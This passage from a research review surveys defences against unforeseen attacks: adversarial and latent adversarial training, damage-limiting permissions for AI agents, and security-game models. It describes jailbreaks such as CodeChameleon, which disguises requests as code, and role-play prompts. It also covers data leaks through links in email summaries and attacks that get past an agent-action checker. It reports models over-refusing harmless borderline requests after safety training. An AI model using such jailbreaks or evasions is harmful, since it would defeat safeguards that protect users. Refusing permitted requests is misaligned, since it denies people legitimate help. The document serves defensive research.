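| CIFAR-100, L∞ | Yes | 49.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% |

A designer who looked only at the training attack would hardly notice the penalty's effect. In the first pair of rows, the penalty raises accuracy by 10.1 points against the worst attack and lowers it by 9.9 points on ordinary pictures, so it improves overall accuracy only if attackers tamper with more than about half of the pictures. In the second pair, the threshold is 22%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the drop in accuracy on ordinary pictures and warn that their bound can be too loose to predict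 the actual loss.

### What later work added

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) drops the requirement that T contain S. It bounds the gap between any two attacks in terms of how far each can move the model's output from its output on the original picture. Training then penalises that distance, which is simpler than comparing every pair of altered pictures.

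*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* reports that, on CIFAR-10, this penalty raised the accuracy of a classifier trained only against L2 attacks from 1.2% to 31.3% under the worst of four attacks. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 91.2% to 89.4%, and training took 17.2 hours instead of 8.7. Training on the worst of all four attacks requires knowing the full list. A model trained this way reached 37.4%, about six points more, but it took 61.1 hours to train and got only 84.3% of ordinary pictures right.

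The result looks much weaker with a longer list. Under the worst of 12 attacks, a somewhat milder version of the penalty raised accuracy only from 0.1% to 5.9%. The best figure in that comparison was 8.4%, for a model that trained against L∞ attacks and used random noise in the penalty. This test is severe because the attacker can use a different attack on each picture. An attacker who had to use the same attack on every picture would choose warping, against which the penalty raises accuracy from 0.8% to 17.4%. Even so, the 31.3% is not a reliable estimate of how the model would do against future attacks.

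A designer can also widen the training set. Perceptual adversarial training replaces the limit on pixel changes with a limit on how different two pictures look. It estimates this with LPIPS, a measure that compares the internal activations of an already trained network on the two pictures. Dai and colleagues tested the method with and without their penalty, using L∞, L2, warping and recolouring attacks:

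| Limit on visible change | Penalty | No attack | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 86.6% | 2.1% |
| 1 | No | 71.6% | 27.8% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 85.1% | 24.9% |

Doubling the limit lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 15 points. The penalty gave nearly as much protection while reducing that accuracy by 1.5 points, but it also lowered accuracy against the L∞ and L2 attacks by about seven points each.

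A perceptual measure has blind spots of its own. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, point out that the network behind LPIPS responds mainly to the main object in a picture. Changes to the background therefore count as small, and the simulated attacker concentrates on them. They went back to plain L2 distance, but charged the attacker for each unit of change instead of setting a fixed limit:

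max over δ of [ loss(x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖₂ ].

The simulated attacker makes large changes to pictures that the model classifies confidently and small ones to pictures it already gets wrong. Training against this attacker gave higher average accuracy on attacks left out of training than the best comparable method, by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The mathematical argument assumes that the new attack has roughly the same L2 size as the training attack. Warping may not meet that condition, because it can change many pixel values without visibly changing the picture much.

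Progress since then seems modest. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews new training objectives, training on several attacks, larger models and combinations of models, and finds limited gains from all of them. It considers that the last two need too many resources for practical use. Artificial tests may also be a poor guide to real conditions. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites earlier evidence that, for models trained from scratch, resistance to artificial distortions is only weakly related to resistance to natural changes in images.

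### Training on changes inside the model

Some researchers simulate attacks inside the model instead, an approach that also suits language models. If f is the part of the model before a chosen layer and g is the part after it, latent adversarial training looks for the parameters that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over small δ of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

In latent adversarial training, a simulated attacker changes the model's internal activations instead of its input. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues hoped that a failure that is hard to trigger with an input would be easier to trigger this way. A developer could then train against the failure without first finding a prompt or picture that causes it.

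They tested the method on an image classifier with 18 attacks left out of training. Latent training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most of the models they saved during ordinary adversarial training were worse against the 18 attacks than before that training. In text classification, however, the advantage of latent training was only about 1%. The results also depended on which layer they changed, and they found no principled way to decide how large δ should be.

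Latent training assumes that the simulated internal states resemble those that real attacks produce. Some simulated states correspond to no possible input, so the developer may spend effort defending against attacks that nobody can carry out. The simulation may also miss states that real attacks produce, because it keeps producing the same kind of failure.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, tackled that last problem. Earlier methods usually pushed a language model towards one fixed harmful answer. Their method searches for many internal changes at once and measures the average shift each causes in a later layer. It scores the shifts together by their nuclear norm. For two shifts of length 1, the score is 2 if they are at right angles and 1.41 if they are identical, so the search favours changes with strong but different effects. The developer then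 trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all of these changes.

The table compares the two approaches under seven kinds of jailbreak. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how fully the model helps with harmful requests under whichever of the seven worked best. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests in the OR-Bench test that the model refused.

| Model | Latent training | Most successful jailbreak | Harmless requests refused |
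|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 49.9 | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One fixed answer | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Many changes | 11.6 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 29.8 | 10.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | One fixed answer | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Many changes | 8.3 | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 74.7 | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | One fixed answer | 22.8 | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Many changes | 11.2 | 4.2% |

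After training with one fixed answer, the most successful jailbreak on all three models was CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as code. That training worked well against most other jailbreaks but lowered CodeChameleon's score by only about three points. Training with many changes lowered the score to between 6 and 9. In a separate test on Qwen, the 64 most dissimilar changes protected the model as well as all 512, so variety seems to matter more than the number of changes.

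The refusal figures may be optimistic because the training data included 1,000 harmless requests from OR-Bench, though not the ones in the test. Users with different requests might be refused more often. The models are also small by current standards. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adding a fixed change to the activations explores only states near those the model already produces.

Other recent work confirms that these drawbacks are common. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) reports steady protection against six families of jailbreak, and reports that older methods of this kind sharply increased refusals of borderline requests. Attacks adapted to its defence worked better than unadapted ones, but still much worse than attacks on the undefended model. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), latent training can need more than 150,000 examples and can make a model much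 less useful. The paper claims that its own method, which trains on general personality traits, gives similar protection with a thousandth of the examples.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

In the two-door building, the owner could put the goods in a safe. The safe would also stop a burglar who came through the skylight, even if the owner had never thought of skylights. Similarly, an AI developer can check what a system is about to do, or restrict what it can do, whatever form the attack takes.

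An assistant that can read email but can't send it will not forward a private message, however an attacker words the instruction. Such a limit works best when ordinary software enforces it, because an attacker can't change that software's rules by rewording a request. The developer must still anticipate every way the system could cause harm. For example, a summary of an email might contain a link that leaks data when the user clicks on it. The limit is also practical only if the user can do without the permission it removes.

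In the game with A, B and C, such a limit reduces the damage from an attack without changing its chance of success. Suppose it caps the loss from any successful attack at 5 and takes no effort away from defending against A and B. The unknown attack C then causes a loss of 5 instead of 6. The cap helps much more against a more dangerous attack. If C could do damage of 20, the loss would be 5 under the cap, compared with an expected loss of 16.5 under the general safeguard with 35% of the effort.

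Outcome checks are more flexible but less certain, because something has to judge whether the outcome is acceptable. DeAction, which checks a web agent's actions against the user's task, let through most of the attacks on Zhang and colleagues' new pages. A check with a clear rule, such as refusing any payment above a set amount, should be harder to get round than one that relies on a model's judgement of what the user wanted.

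Both measures replace a list of attacks with a list of harms, which is often shorter and changes less. New ways of tricking an email assistant, for example, appear much more often than new things it could do with an email. The advantage is smaller for a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions, because the answer itself is the harm. The defender has no separate permission to remove, and the check has to recognise a dangerous answer in any form the attacker can ask for.

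### Choosing a defence when the numbers are uncertain

In security games, a defender that is unsure of its model can replace a single value with an uncertainty set, which is a range or list of values it considers possible. It then chooses the defence with the best worst case over that set.

With a coverage of 1/3 on A, the defender loses 2.67 if A is worth 4 to the attacker, but 6.67 if it is worth 5. A defender who thinks the value lies between 3 and 5 can raise A's coverage to just over 5/13, or about 0.38. The attacker then prefers B at every value in the range, and the defender loses about 3.08. If the range extends to 10, the same reasoning gives the cautious split of 5/9 and 4/9 again.

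Preparing for the worst case can lead to larger losses than necessary if that case is unlikely. Some researchers instead limit the defender's largest possible shortfall from what it would have achieved had it known the attacker's type. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) cites earlier work that does this for a list of attacker types. If A may be worth 4 or 10, depending on the type, the cautious split loses 1.78 more than necessary when A is worth 4. Giving A a coverage of about 0.46 reduces the largest shortfall to 0.99, but raises the loss when A is worth 10 from 4.44 to 5.43.

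These methods can handle wrong numbers, but they can't handle attacks missing from the list. The defender could add an entry for "some other attack worth up to 6", but couldn't direct specific effort at it without knowing what would stop the attack. Only something like the general safeguard or the cap on damage would help.

### Choosing among equally good defences

When a game has several optimal commitments, the defender can choose the one that also does best if the attacker does something unexpected. This is called equilibrium refinement. *Equilibrium Refinement in Security Games with Arbitrary Scheduling Constraints* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one guard and three targets. The defender loses 3 if the first or second target is successfully attacked, and 6 if the third is. The guard can protect the first and third targets together, the second alone or the third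 alone.

| Time on first and third | Time on second | Time on third alone | Loss from first | Loss from second | Loss from third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both plans limit a perfect attacker to 2, and no plan can do better, because the guard has to split the time between the second and third targets. Under the plan in the lower row, the defender loses only 1 if the attacker chooses the first target. Under the other plan, the guard spends a third of the time protecting only the third target, when the guard could have protected the first as well.

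Wang and colleagues rank the targets by how attractive they are to the attacker. Their method first minimises the loss from the attacker's best choice, then the loss from the next best choice in case something prevents the first, and so on. In a zero-sum game, it first finds the smallest set of targets that can tie for best. It then fixes the coverage of those targets and repeats the process for the rest. With n targets, this takes at most on the order of n³ linear programs.

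The improvement doesn't weaken the defence against a perfect attacker, but it requires more than one optimal defence, and the zero-sum A and B game has only one optimal split. The method also ranks only the targets in the model. A developer can extend the idea by testing equally good defences on attacks that weren't used to design them. For example, two ways of protecting A might work equally well against A, while only one also gives some protection against C.

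### When changing the defence helps

Changing a defence over time can help if the attacker needs to know its current state. Kouam and Rass describe a network with two short routes to a valuable system. Each gives the attacker an 80% chance of success if unguarded, and a longer route gives a 35% chance. The defender can guard one point. If the attacker can see which one, they take an unguarded short route and succeed 80% of the time. If the defender keeps choosing at random between the two short routes and hides the choice, the attacker's chance falls to 40%.

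Kouam and Rass don't allow the defender to randomise, because they think organisations need clear instructions. In their model, the defender benefits from the attacker's uncertainty about a fixed choice. They prove that a defence designed for uncertain attackers does at least as well, on average, as one designed for attackers who see everything. The proof assumes that the defender is right about how the attackers' beliefs are distributed. An attacker who had learned the actual choice could do better than the defender expected.

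Frequent changes are most useful against attacks that take many steps. In their model, the defender returns at random times and the attacker moves in between. If the attacker takes steps at rate λ and the defender returns at rate λ_D, the chance of completing at least n steps before the defender returns is

(λ ÷ (λ + λ_D))ⁿ.

The same formula applies to a changing defence if each change forces the attacker to start again. The table shows the effect of changing the defence twice as often.

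| Steps the attack needs | Average of four steps between changes | Average of two steps between changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 67% |
| 3 | 51% | 30% |
| 10 | 11% | 2% |

Frequent changes may seriously delay an intruder who has to map a company's network, but they will hardly affect someone with a jailbreak that works on the first prompt.

The versions of the defence must also have different weaknesses. A defender who alternates between complete protection of A and complete protection of B still loses 6 to C every time. If one of two versions happened to stop C and the defender chose between them at random for each request, the expected loss from a single attempt would fall to 3. An attacker who could retry without penalty would still get through before long.

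### When specific defences are the better choice

General protection can increase the average loss if few attackers have a new attack. Spending 35% of the effort on the general safeguard gives a lower average loss than ignoring C only if the chance that the attacker has C exceeds about 33%. With the weaker safeguard, which stops 20% per unit of effort, that chance must exceed about 73%.

Some evidence suggests that most attacks use known methods. *CHASE* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which 98% of jailbreak prompts found in circulation used some kind of pretending, and 90% used role-play. A filter aimed at familiar role-play prompts could stop many attackers who only copy what others have published. It would also take little compute to run, and need not affect requests that look nothing like those prompts.

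Broader protection can lead to more refusals of harmless requests. *CHASE* trains a defender against an attacker that invents its own wording through trial and error, and reports wider protection than training on fixed templates. But the resulting model also refuses harmless requests for fiction, role-play and games. On Llama-3-8B, the training with many internal changes led to about 95 extra refusals per 1,000 borderline harmless requests. A service that receives many such requests and few unfamiliar attacks may reasonably prefer a narrower defence.

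The argument is weaker when attackers adapt, because the share of new attacks depends on the defence. Attackers may have used role-play so often because it worked, and a filter that stops it gives them a reason to look for something else. If a log shows few attacks from C, attackers may not have C, or they may not have needed it yet. The possible damage also matters. If C could cause a loss of 100, the safeguard with 35% of the effort would reduce that loss by 17.5, and would be worth having even if only about 3% of attackers could use C.
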